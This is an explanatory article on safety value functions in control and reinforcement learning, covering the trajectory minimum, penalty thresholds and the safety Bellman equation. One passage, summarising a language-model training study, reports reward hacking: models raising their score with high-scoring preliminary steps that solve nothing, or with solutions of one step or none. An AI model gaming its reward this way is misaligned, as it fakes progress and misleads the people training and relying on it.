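# Why safety value functions take the minimum over time instead of a cumulative reward, and what this means for remembering past failures

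## What does a safety value function measure?

A safety value function assigns a number to every state a controlled system can be in, such as a car's speed and distance from a wall. The number is the system's distance from failure at the worst moment of its future if it acts as well as it can from now on. The system can avoid failure forever if the number is positive, but not if it is negative. Control engineers developed these functions for problems such as keeping aircraft apart. Since 2018, researchers have also computed them with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning normally scores behaviour by adding up rewards over time, whereas a safety value depends only on the worst moment.

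### States, margins and rewards

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one instant that affects what can happen next. For a car, this includes position, speed and heading. An *action* is a choice the controller can make at that instant, such as how hard to brake, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Following a policy from a state x produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with x₀ = x. The examples below are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy with some randomness will probably have a non-zero chance of failing from most states, so the useful quantity in that case is the probability of failure.

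The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. These states can be defined by more than position. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a small race car as their running example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. The car fails if it leaves the track, turns too fast, or has a speed outside the range from 0.1 to 1.5 metres per second. A parked car therefore counts as having failed, because the designers of the problem chose to set a minimum speed.

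A *margin function*, l(x), gives each state a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The usual choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest failure state if the state is outside the set, and minus the distance to the nearest state outside the set if it is inside. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, note that a suitable margin function always exists, since the signed distance is one. In practice, they limit its values to between −L and L, for some constant L.

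Reinforcement learning instead assigns a reward to each step. The *cumulative reward* of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards, usually weighted so that later ones count less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as the same reward received now.

Algorithms can't add up every possible future one by one, so they usually rely on a *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states one step later. For cumulative reward, the value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the best value available at the next step. The equation also works as an update rule, because putting any guess at the value function into the right-hand side gives a new guess. The true value function is a *fixed point* of this update, meaning that the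 update leaves it unchanged.

Whether repeated updates converge to a fixed point depends on the update rule. A *contraction* is an update that shrinks the distance between any two functions by a constant factor below 1. For example, with ordinary numbers, the rule "halve the number and add 1" has the fixed point 2. Starting at 10, it gives 6, then 4, then 3, and the gap to 2 halves every time. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. For discounted sums of rewards, the constant factor is γ, as Akametalu and colleagues explain. The safety value also has a Bellman equation, with a minimum in place of the usual sum, but its update is not a contraction without discounting.

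### The best worst moment

The *trajectory minimum* is the lowest margin reached at any time on a trajectory:

min over t ≥ 0 of l(x_t)

If it is negative, the system was in the failure set at some moment. If it is positive, the system never was. The *safety value* is the best trajectory minimum that any policy can secure from a given start:

V(x) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of l(x_t) )

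Papers often use the supremum and infimum instead of the maximum and minimum, because over infinite time a trajectory's margin can approach a lowest value without reaching it. The difference matters only in borderline cases.

The sign of V(x) shows whether failure can be avoided forever from state x. V(x) takes the minimum over time, so a single moment of failure makes a policy's value negative, and then the maximum over policies, so one policy that always avoids failure is enough to make V(x) positive. The states with a positive value form the *safe set*, which Wang and colleagues stress is the largest possible. A more conservative analysis might certify only states where the car is slow and far from the wall, whereas the safe set includes every state from which some policy avoids failure.

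A safety value function uses a number to answer a yes-or-no question because well-developed methods exist for optimising numerical payoffs. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this step as turning a "game of kind", in which the system either reaches the set or does not, into a "game of degree", which has a numerical payoff. Comparing the result with zero then answers the original question.

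The number itself is also useful. If the margin is a distance in metres, V(x) = 5 means that the best policy can stay at least 5 metres clear of failure forever, and that no policy can guarantee more. A controller can therefore choose the action that leads to the state with the highest value. A list of safe states would not rank them, and the ranking is most useful while the system is still safe and the choice of action still matters.

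The size of a safety value, however, depends on the choice of margin function. Doubling every margin doubles every safety value, though rescaling the margins never changes a value's sign. The race car's failure set mixes metres from the track edge with metres per second from the speed limit, so the size has no natural unit unless the designer picks one. Comparing sizes between two problems, or between two margin functions for the same problem, therefore means little.

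### Failed, doomed and safe states

The present moment is part of the trajectory, so V(x) can never exceed the current margin l(x), though it can be far lower. The signs of the two values separate three kinds of state. A *failed* state lies in the failure set, so its margin is negative. A *doomed* state lies outside the failure set, but every policy eventually leads into it, so the state's margin is positive and its safety value is negative. A *safe* state has a positive safety value. Fernández Fisac's lecture slides in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* make the same distinction and use the word "unsafe" for the doomed states.

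Suppose, for example, that a car is heading straight for a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared but cannot steer. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at a speed of 20. The best policy is to brake at once, and the margin, which is the distance to the wall, is then smallest when the car halts. The safety value is therefore the car's current distance to the wall minus its stopping distance. A negative value represents how far the car would travel into the wall while braking if the wall did not stop it.

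| Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin l | Safety value V | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 5 | safe |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 13.75 | safe |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | −5 | doomed |
| −1 (inside the wall) | 8 | −1 | −5 | failed |

The second and third rows have the same margin and differ only in speed, and nothing has gone wrong in either. The third and fourth rows lie on one trajectory, because a car that brakes from 20 metres at full speed later reaches the state in the fourth row. Its safety value stays at −5 throughout, because the outcome was already determined when it began braking.

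The car in the third row also shows why the definition covers all future time. After one second of hard braking, it has travelled 16 metres and is still 4 metres from the wall, so a check that covered only that second would pass it. It hits the wall about 0.4 seconds later, at roughly 9 metres per second. Extending the horizon can lower the value but never raise it, because a longer horizon adds moments at which the system could fail. Wang and colleagues observe that for many systems the value stops changing once the horizon is long enough for the controller to react and avoid failure. They also computed safe sets for their race car at several speeds, and the safe region shrinks inward from the track edges as the speed rises.

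Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, treat this as the basic problem of safety-critical control. In their example, a car approaches a traffic jam. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can put the car in a state where braking can no longer prevent one. They apply the same idea to a hypothetical chatbot that tells a child to heat food in a bowl. The advice breaks no rule when the chatbot gives it, but it leads to harm if the child later puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

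*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) applies this kind of analysis to air traffic, where failure is any state in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally. It computes the states from which one aircraft, flying as badly as possible, could force that outcome on the other. This region stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because aircraft always move forward. On about 1,600 examples with data from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Including an opponent makes the test stricter, because a state counts as safe only if some policy works against everything the opponent might do. The simpler setting with one controller and no opponent is enough for the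 questions that follow.

### Other signs and other names

From here on, positive values mean safe. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, uses this convention, as do Wang and colleagues. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), positive values measure violation, so the worst moment is the maximum over time and the best policy minimises it. Converting such a result means changing the signs of the margin and the value, and swapping maxima and minima.

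The conversion sometimes recovers only part of the value. Ganai and colleagues define a cost that is positive where there is a violation and zero elsewhere. Every safe state then has the value zero, whether it has 5 metres to spare or 5 centimetres.

Reachability papers often use the name "target set" even for a set the controller is trying to stay out of. They also differ on a value of exactly zero, which Wang and colleagues count as safe and Akametalu and colleagues count as unsafe.

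### Where the idea comes from

The safety value comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control theory method for finding the starting states from which a controller can keep a system out of a given set. The method is named after the partial differential equation whose solution is the value function. Mitchell and colleagues trace their approach to Rufus Isaacs, who began working in the 1950s on when a pursuer can catch an evader. Their algorithm solves the equation on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In 2005, it handled three variables comfortably but was slow with five. From 2014, researchers used reachability, with a known or estimated model of the dynamics, as a protective layer that overrode a learned controller near danger. In 2018, Akametalu and colleagues introduced a discounted form of the reachability problem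 whose update is a contraction, which allowed reinforcement learning algorithms to be applied to the problem itself. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, then used such algorithms to approximate safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. They describe the usual additive payoff as unsuitable for reasoning about safety.

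### A four-state example

A four-state system is small enough to work through by hand, and it includes a failure followed by a good outcome, the case where sums and minimums give different results.

| State | Margin l | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B or C |
| B | −1 (failure) | G |
| C | 1 | C |
| G | 3 | G |

Suppose a robot starts at A, where it makes its only choice between two paths. One path goes through B, where the robot scrapes an obstacle, and then to G, an open floor where it stays with plenty of room on every side. The other leads to C, a narrow bay where it stays with little room but touches nothing. The two possible trajectories are A, B, G, G, G, ... and A, C, C, C, .... The collision at B does not end the run, and the state G is the same whether the robot started there or arrived after the collision.

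## Why not maximise a sum of rewards?

A designer can always give failure a negative reward and maximise the sum of rewards with well-tested reinforcement learning algorithms, but rewards elsewhere on the trajectory can outweigh that penalty. Some carefully designed sums avoid this problem, so the case for the minimum depends on what those sums require and what they leave out.

### How later rewards pay for a failure

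Suppose that the reward in each state of the four-state example is the state's margin, and that γ = 0.9. A reward of r on every step from now on has a discounted total of r/(1 − γ), so staying at G is worth 3/0.1 = 30 to a robot that is already there. The robot that goes through B arrives at G two steps after the start, and its total is

2 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 30 = 2 − 0.9 + 24.3 = 25.4

The robot that turns into the bay at C collects 2 at the start and then 1 on every later step:

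2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11

Maximising the sum therefore sends the robot through the obstacle. The trajectory minimum is −1 on that path and 1 on the path into the bay, so maximising the minimum sends the robot into the bay.

The collision takes only 0.9 off the total, while the open floor behind it adds 24.3. Larger margins on the open floor would widen the gap between the sums, but the minimum would stay at −1, because no later margin can raise the lowest one.

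Whether the robot prefers to collide depends on the discount factor γ. The path through B beats the path through C by γ(4γ − 2)/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5. The difference is 14.4 at γ = 0.9 and about 194 at γ = 0.99, so the more weight the robot gives to the future, the more it gains by colliding. A robot with γ = 0.4 would choose the bay, but only because it gives little weight to the open floor, and it would give equally little weight to a collision several steps ahead. In its summary of the 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues, the Alignment Newsletter describes the same problem more generally, saying that an agent would violate a constraint now if that led to higher reward later.

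For many tasks, designers want this kind of compensation. A delivery robot should accept a slow first street if it leads to a fast road. But no later gain should make it acceptable to enter a failure set.

### Experiments that compare the two objectives

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues ran an early direct comparison in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their task was a *reach-avoid problem*, where the system must reach a target set without entering the failure set first. They scored each moment of a trajectory by either the distance inside the target at that moment or the lowest safety margin up to then, whichever was smaller. The trajectory's score is the highest of these values. If positive numbers mean success, the score is positive only when the system reaches the target without failing on the way.

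The system was a point on a plane that moved upwards at a constant speed and could drift left, drift right or go straight. It had to reach a box without touching three obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. For the sum of rewards, Hsu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a step into the target, −ρ for a step into the failure set and zero for any other step. They trained a neural network on each objective 50 times and measured how often the resulting policy succeeded over 1,281 episodes.

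The policy trained on the sum succeeded from a reasonable set of starting points with a penalty of ρ = 1, but not with ρ = 0.1. The reach-avoid objective reached a higher final success rate than the sum with ρ = 1 and trained much faster than the sum with ρ = 0.1. Even with ρ = 1, the paths learned from the sum often passed close to the obstacles. The sum doesn't discourage this, because a path that barely misses an obstacle collects the same rewards as one that stays far from it.

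Hsu and colleagues then built a second environment with two thin obstacles below the target. They trained policies to maximise the sum of rewards under two rules for ending an episode. Under "End", the point could pass through the obstacles, and an episode stopped only at the outer boundary. Under "Fail", an episode also stopped when the point hit an obstacle. The reach-avoid policy gave the right outcome almost everywhere, except in some regions near the upper edge of the set of successful starting points. The policies trained on the sum with "End" gave the right outcome only near the target. Those trained with "Fail" did better, especially at the sides, but still hit the obstacles when they started in the central region below them.

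These two results probably have different causes. Under "End", the problem is the reward. The point loses ρ only on steps inside an obstacle, and crossing a thin obstacle takes few steps, so it loses little before it starts to gain 1 on every step inside the target. Under "Fail", a collision ends the episode and forfeits the target's reward, so the policy with the highest sum goes round the obstacles, but training didn't find it. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changes so abruptly at the top of an obstacle that the target's reward doesn't spread easily to the states below. They describe sums as "proxies" for the property the system needs, whereas the reach-avoid objective encodes it exactly.

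However, Hsu and colleagues discounted the two objectives differently, using γ = 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the reach-avoid objective. An event 100 steps ahead has less than 1% of its full weight with the lower value and 99% with the higher one, so the discounting may explain some of the difference in results. The experiments show that an ordinary sum is easy to get wrong, not that every sum fails.

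Newer evidence comes from a different field, the training of language models. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three base models to solve mathematics problems, using a separate model to score every step of a solution. Training collapsed almost at once when they added up the scores of future steps. When they used the lowest future score instead, the models did about as well as models trained on whether the final answer was correct, and took 30% as many training steps.

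In one of their training examples, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking, which scored well, and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Training with the sum made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model could improve its score by thinking without solving anything. With the minimum, every step became less likely, and the first wrong step dropped the most. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the effect of the sum a structural bias, because a few high-reward steps can make up for incorrect ones.

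Cheng and colleagues also give a numerical reason for the collapse. A sum can grow with the number of steps, while a minimum always stays within the range of the individual scores. The minimum did not remove every loophole, however, as they also found models writing solutions with one step or none. Removing steps can never lower the minimum, so it may even reward short solutions. Their best model combined the step scores with correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. A bad line in a proof is much easier to recover from than a collision, so these results support the point about compensation more than any claim about physical safety.

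*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that optimises the reach-avoid objective directly on control problems. It compares this method with two common alternatives, optimising a sum with a fixed penalty weight and using methods that limit costs. The alternatives also received extra rewards for approaching the target, to help them learn. The paper reports that the direct method performed better and attributes the gap to a structural mismatch between the alternatives' objectives and the task.

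### A large enough penalty

An obvious reply is that the penalties in the failed examples were too small. In the four-state example, replace the reward at B with −p. The robot at B can look forward to rewards at G worth 3γ/(1 − γ), which is 27 when γ = 0.9. If it had gone to C instead, the rewards from that moment on would be worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10. The penalty has to cover the difference:

p > (3γ − 1)/(1 − γ)

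This threshold is 17 at γ = 0.9 and 197 at γ = 0.99, so a penalty of 20 keeps the robot out of the obstacle at the lower discount factor but not at the higher one. The threshold also depends on rewards far from the failure. If the reward at G rose from 3 to 5, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would rise from 17 to 35, even though the collision would be the same.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that a finite threshold exists for a wide class of problems. They call a value function *safe* if all of its optimal policies avoid failure whenever possible and earn as much reward as any policy that does so. Despite the similar name, a safe value function is an ordinary sum of rewards with a penalty for failure, not a safety value.

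The proof compares safe states with doomed ones. From a doomed state, every policy eventually incurs the penalty p, so raising p lowers the state's value without limit. From a safe state, at least one policy never incurs the penalty, so the state's value can't fall below that policy's return. Once p is large enough, every action that leaves the safe set has a lower value than every action that stays inside, so an optimal policy never leaves. Raising p further does no harm, because it doesn't lower the return of a policy that never fails.

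The theorem assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits and that the dynamics are deterministic. It also assumes that the failure set is *absorbing*, meaning that the system cannot leave it after entering. Finally, there must be some number of steps T within which every policy fails from every doomed state. For discrete time steps, a penalty above the following threshold is then enough:

p* = [ R_out × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_low ] / γᵀ

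R_out is the highest reward available outside the safe set. R_leave is the highest reward for any action whose next state is outside it, and R_stay is the lowest reward for any action whose next state is inside it. V_low is the lowest total reward the best safe policy earns from any safe state. The expression in square brackets is an upper bound on what the system could gain by giving up safety. Dividing by γᵀ accounts for the delay before the penalty arrives, so the threshold grows exponentially with T. At γ = 0.9, a delay of 20 steps multiplies the threshold by about 8, and a delay of 100 steps by about 38,000.

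The robot in the four-state example leaves the failure set, so it doesn't meet the third condition. Massiani and colleagues note that the result still holds in such cases with a higher threshold, because discounting limits the reward the system can collect after failing. The threshold in the example is 17 only because the robot can collect that later reward. If the run stopped at B, any positive penalty would keep the robot away.

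Massiani and colleagues derive an exact formula for the penalty threshold in an example where a robot drives along a shelf and can fall off one end. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where it loses nothing, and it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling. The designer has accidentally rewarded falling, so only the penalty at the bottom discourages it. For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and rewards discounted by a factor of e per unit of time, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 295 if it takes five.

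Giving the future more weight lowers the threshold at first, because the penalty is discounted less, but the threshold rises again if the robot also gives more weight to the points it loses while driving to the far end. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest sign of inevitable failure. For the shelf, that is the moment the robot leaves the edge, since waiting until it hits the ground requires a larger penalty.

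In another of their examples, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is for sitting still at the right distance, any positive penalty makes the value function safe. A designer might instead reward the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, to give the learning algorithm more feedback. The satellite then receives rewards in some doomed states, where it is at the right distance but moving too fast to recover. The required penalty rises to 111, even though the rewards are at most 1. With a different reward that discourages high speed and fuel use, the required penalty is 136.

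That last case also shows that avoiding failure and identifying the safe set are separate problems. For the satellite with the speed and fuel costs, the threshold between safe and doomed states lay between −4.54 and −4.53. A threshold of zero, which a safety value uses, would have classified some safe states as doomed. A designer who wants to know which states are safe has to find the threshold as well as a sufficient penalty.

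The bound on the time to failure is harder to satisfy than it looks. It holds for the braking car, because a car doing at most 20 metres per second can put off a crash for at most 2.5 seconds by braking. But a pole that has just passed the point where its motor could still save it may fall very slowly, and the closer it starts to that point, the longer it takes, so no single time limit covers all such states. Massiani and colleagues show that in continuous time the condition rules out the smooth dynamics that control engineers usually assume, though they argue that real systems often do fail within a bounded time. Any simulation with a finite number of states also satisfies the condition.

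A penalty also works poorly when the designer wants to allow some risk. In a two-state example, Massiani and colleagues give the system a choice between staying safe for no reward and failing for a reward of 1. The designer permits a small discounted risk, and the best policy within that limit chooses failure 10% of the time. No penalty reliably produces this policy, because the best choice is always to fail when the penalty is below 10 and never to fail when it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two choices scores the same.

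Penalties have nevertheless done well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods met the safety constraints and outperformed algorithms designed to handle them. They leave open whether their guarantee still holds when a neural network approximates the value function. The proof relies on the values of doomed and safe states being independent, but changing a network's output for a doomed state can also change its output for a safe one.

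### A reward that is never positive

If every reward is zero apart from the penalty for failure, no gain can offset a failure, so any positive penalty is enough, as Massiani and colleagues point out. In the four-state example, with a reward of −1 at B and zero everywhere else, the path through B scores −0.9 and the safe path into the bay scores 0. The safe path scores higher for any positive γ.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* to recover reachable sets exactly from a sum, without requiring the run to stop when the system enters the set. They work in continuous time, where the sum becomes an integral, and pose the problem as reaching a set at the lowest cost. The running cost is zero outside the set, and at every point inside it some action makes the cost negative. They prove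 that the lowest possible total is negative exactly when some policy can reach the set before the deadline, and zero otherwise.

If no policy reaches the set, the cost is always zero, so the lowest total is zero. Now suppose some policy does reach the set. The set is open, so every point in it has some space around it that also belongs to the set, and a system that moves continuously must stay inside for at least a short time. During that time, the policy can choose an action with a cost of at most −η, for some positive η. If the system stays for a time δ, this adds at most −ηδ to the total. Nothing has to cancel this negative amount, because the cost is zero outside the set and zero-cost actions inside it leave the total unchanged.

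The argument still holds with discounting, which multiplies each moment's cost by a positive weight. This can bring a negative cost closer to zero but can't make it zero or positive, so the sign of the value marks the same set for every discount rate. Discounted versions of the minimum don't generally have this guarantee. With discounting, the update is also a contraction.

Solanki and colleagues state that the proofs carry over to avoiding a failure set if the controller maximises the total instead of minimising it. The argument is short for deterministic dynamics with finitely many states and actions. If every failed state has a negative reward and every other state has zero reward, no trajectory can have a total above zero, and the total is zero if and only if the trajectory never enters the failure set. The best total is therefore zero in the safe set and negative everywhere else.

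In continuous time, every action inside the failure set must have a negative reward, because the controller would otherwise choose one with no penalty. There may also be a borderline state from which every policy fails, but the time spent in failure can be made arbitrarily short. The best total would then approach zero even though no policy is safe.

The weakness of this method is that a negative value can be extremely close to zero. With a reward of −1 for failure and γ = 0.9, a failure 100 steps ahead gives a value of about −0.00003, which an approximate value function could easily fail to distinguish from zero. Solanki and colleagues also assume that the cost changes continuously, so it must approach zero at the edge of the failure set, and a shallow or short entry contributes very little. They tested the method on a system with only two state variables, position and velocity, for which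 they could compute the right answer separately.

### Ending the episode at failure

Ending the run at the first failure also prevents later rewards from outweighing it, without an extra penalty. If the run in the four-state example ends at B, the robot that goes there scores 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, while the robot in the bay still scores 11.

This works because surviving earns a positive reward in the example. If we subtract 4 from every reward, A, B and C are worth −2, −5 and −3. If the run ends at B, the path through it scores −2 − 4.5 = −6.5, while the path into the bay scores −2 − 27 = −29, so colliding becomes the better choice because it ends the losses. Subtracting the same amount from every reward wouldn't change which path scores higher if both runs went on forever, but here one of them ends early. A designer who ends the episode at failure therefore also has to choose rewards that make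 surviving score higher than failing.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the reward. They train a *safety filter*, a component that changes a proposed action when it would risk failure. The filter receives 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) at failure, which ends the episode. If failure comes after T safe steps, the sum is

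(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is −10 for immediate failure, about 3 for failure after 10 steps, and 10 for a run that never fails. The sum always increases with survival time, so it is another way to measure time to failure. When chance is involved, Eisele and colleagues use the same relationship to turn the value into a lower bound on the expected time to failure.

You can't tell from the sign of this value whether a state is in the safe set. At γ = 0.9, a state from which failure is inevitable still has a positive value if the system can survive for seven steps first. Only a value of exactly 10 means that the system never fails, and a state that leads to failure after 50 steps has a value of 9.9. This may not matter much for choosing actions, since the filter only has to prefer longer survival, but it matters more for certifying that a state is safe forever.

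The reward can support a working system. Eisele and colleagues tested the filter on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. It reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with the other methods, and on the cart task it failed at most once in each of ten runs. But the experiments do not show whether a minimum would have done better or worse, because they did not isolate the effect of the reward. The filter also learned to avoid states where its model of the dynamics was unreliable, and removing other parts of the design made the results worse.

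A sum can also equal a probability. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, consider the chance of reaching a target before failure within a time limit. Written directly, this probability involves a product of yes-or-no terms, because a single failure has to cancel any later success. They turn it into a sum by making both the target and the failure set absorbing and by adding the remaining time to the state. The system receives a reward of 1 at the deadline if it is in the target, and no other reward, so the average total over many runs is the probability of success. The method works with γ = 1 because each run has at most one reward and a finite deadline.

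When the goal is just to avoid failure, only the failure set is absorbing, and every run that is still safe at the deadline gets a reward of 1. In the four-state example, a robot that enters B would then stay there and score 0, while one in the bay would score 1. Without the absorbing rule, the first robot would be safe at G by the deadline and would also score 1, despite its collision at B.

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) drops the deadline. For a fixed policy, it sets the value to 0 in the failure set, 1 in the target, and the average value of the next state everywhere else. The solution is the probability of reaching the target safely, provided that every run eventually ends in one set or the other. Without this condition, the equation can have many solutions. For example, if the bay at C is neither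 a failure nor a target, the equation there only requires the value of C to equal itself, so any number satisfies it.

Without a target, the probability of failure can become useless over an unlimited time horizon. A robot with a 1% chance of failing on each step has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 steps, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. As Fontanari and colleagues note, the eventual failure probability may then be 1 across much of the state space, so the value does little to distinguish better states from worse ones. The designer can restore the distinction by adding a target, a deadline or a discount factor, but each changes what the value measures.

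### What the minimum adds

A sum can therefore keep a system out of the failure set, and some sums identify the safe set exactly. Sums still differ from the minimum in how they treat trajectories that never fail. Suppose the robot at A has a third option, a gap N that also leads to the open floor at G. At N, the robot passes the obstacle without touching it, with a margin of 0.1. The table scores all three paths with γ = 0.9. For the last sum, the deadline can be any time after the second step.

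| Scoring rule | Through the obstacle (B) | Into the bay (C) | Through the gap (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of margins | 25.4 | 11 | 26.4 |
| Sum of margins, with −20 at B | 8.3 | 11 | 26.4 |
| Sum of −1 at B and 0 elsewhere | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of 1 per safe step, with −10 at failure and then stop | −8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 if still safe at the deadline, with B absorbing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trajectory minimum | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |

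A penalty of 20 makes the collision the worst choice but doesn't change the gap's score, because nothing fails there. The later rewards at G still outweigh the near miss. The sum that is never positive gives every safe path a score of zero, so the bay and the gap tie. Rewards for survival and probabilities of safety also leave them tied. The minimum ranks the bay first because, when each path is closest to failure, the bay path is ten times as far from it as the gap path.

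That ranking matters if the model of the robot is slightly wrong. An error that moves the robot half a unit closer to the obstacle would cause a collision in the gap but not in the bay. If the model is exact, both paths are equally safe, and the gap might reasonably be the better choice for a robot with a task. The minimum does not account for the task, so something else has to represent it.

The minimum also ignores how long a failure lasts. A robot that scrapes the obstacle for one step and one that stays wedged against it forever both have a minimum of −1. With a reward of −1 per step in failure and zero elsewhere, their discounted sums would be −0.9 and −9. If failure is unavoidable and its duration affects the damage, the sum contains information that the minimum lacks.

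The minimum has no penalty to tune, although the designer still has to choose a margin function. Choosing a poor margin function is less serious than setting a penalty too low, which can make failure optimal. As long as the margins have the right signs, no failing trajectory can score better than a safe one.

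## How does the worst moment become a one-step recursion?

Like the Bellman equation for a sum, the *safety Bellman equation* ties the value of each state to the values one step later:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of V(next state) }

### Deriving the equation

Take a single trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, .... The smallest number in a list is either the first entry or the smallest of the others, so

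min over t ≥ 0 of l(x_t) = min{ l(x₀), min over t ≥ 1 of l(x_t) }

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) splits the minimum in the same way for the related problem of reaching a set and calls the two parts the "stopping branch" and the "continuation branch".

The controller cannot change the present margin l(x₀), because the system is already at x₀. Its first action determines x₁, and its later actions determine the states after that.

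Once the system is at x₁, its future margins depend on x₁ and the later actions, but not on how it got there. They don't depend on the time either, because the dynamics never change. Akametalu and colleagues use this fact in their proof when they restart the clock at the end of the first interval. The controller at x₁ therefore faces the same problem as one that starts there, so the best minimum it can secure is V(x₁).

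V(x₁) can replace the continuation in the formula because the best continuation from x₁ is also best for the whole trajectory. For a given first action, let y be the lowest margin over the rest of the trajectory. The later actions should maximise min{l(x₀), y}, which never falls as y rises, so the continuation with the highest y achieves the maximum. For example, suppose the present margin is 2 and the possible continuations have minimums of −1, 1 and 5. Combining each with the present margin gives −1, 1 and 2, and the best is 2. Picking the best continuation first gives min{2, 5}, which is also 2. The maximum over later actions can therefore move inside the minimum, where it becomes V(x₁). Choosing the best first action then gives the safety Bellman equation.

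This step doesn't work for every way of scoring a trajectory. If the score were the product of the margins, a present margin of −1 would reverse the ranking of the continuations, so the best continuation would be the one with the lowest product. Jones and Peet (2020), in *A Generalization of Bellman's Equation with Application to Path Planning, Obstacle Avoidance*, prove a general version of the step for problems with finitely many time steps. Apart from some technical conditions, it requires only that the combined score never fall as the future value rises. Their result covers sums, for which it reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, and the maximum over time, which becomes the minimum when the signs change.

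### How it differs from the equation for a sum

The two equations have almost the same form:

Sum of rewards: V(x) = r(x) + γ × max over actions of V(next state)

Trajectory minimum: V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of V(next state) }

Apart from the discount factor, the safety equation differs from the equation for the sum only by taking a minimum instead of adding. Raising the best next value by 1 always raises the present value of the sum by γ, but it doesn't change the present safety value if the present margin is already lower than the next value. The recursion therefore prevents later success from offsetting a failure.

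The equation also shows that always moving to the next state with the highest value is an optimal policy. Because V(x) is never higher than the best next value, the value never falls along the resulting trajectory. The margin at each state is at least as high as the value there, so the margin never drops below V(x₀).

Other policies can do equally well. Suppose a state has a margin of 1 and its two actions lead to states with values of 2 and 3. Both actions secure a minimum of 1, so both are optimal. Jones and Peet prove that every optimal sequence of actions follows the recursion if the combined value strictly rises with the future value. A sum meets this condition but a minimum doesn't. The general theorem on optimal values in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) requires the same condition, so it doesn't apply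 directly to the minimum.

These ties matter in reinforcement learning, where many algorithms learn a value Q(x, a) for each action a in each state x. Wang and colleagues give a safety version equivalent to Q(x, a) = min{l(x), V(next state)}. In the example above, both actions have a Q-value of 1, although one leads to a state with more room. To choose that action, a controller has to compare the values of the next states instead.

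### Solving the four-state example

In the four-state example, the robot stays at G or C forever once it gets there, so the definition gives V(G) = 3 and V(C) = 1. The recursion alone would not settle these two values, since V(G) = min{3, V(G)} holds for any number up to 3. The other two follow from it:

V(B) = min{ −1, V(G) } = min{ −1, 3 } = −1

V(A) = min{ 2, max( V(B), V(C) ) } = min{ 2, max(−1, 1) } = 1

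The robot at A should therefore turn into the bay at C, as the direct comparison of the two trajectories also showed.

For larger systems, *value iteration* finds the values by applying the equation repeatedly. It starts with V = l, and each sweep updates every state using the values from the previous sweep.

| Sweep | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (V = l) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
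| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Only A's value changes, because only its margin is higher than the best value achievable afterward. The second sweep changes nothing, so the values have reached a fixed point.

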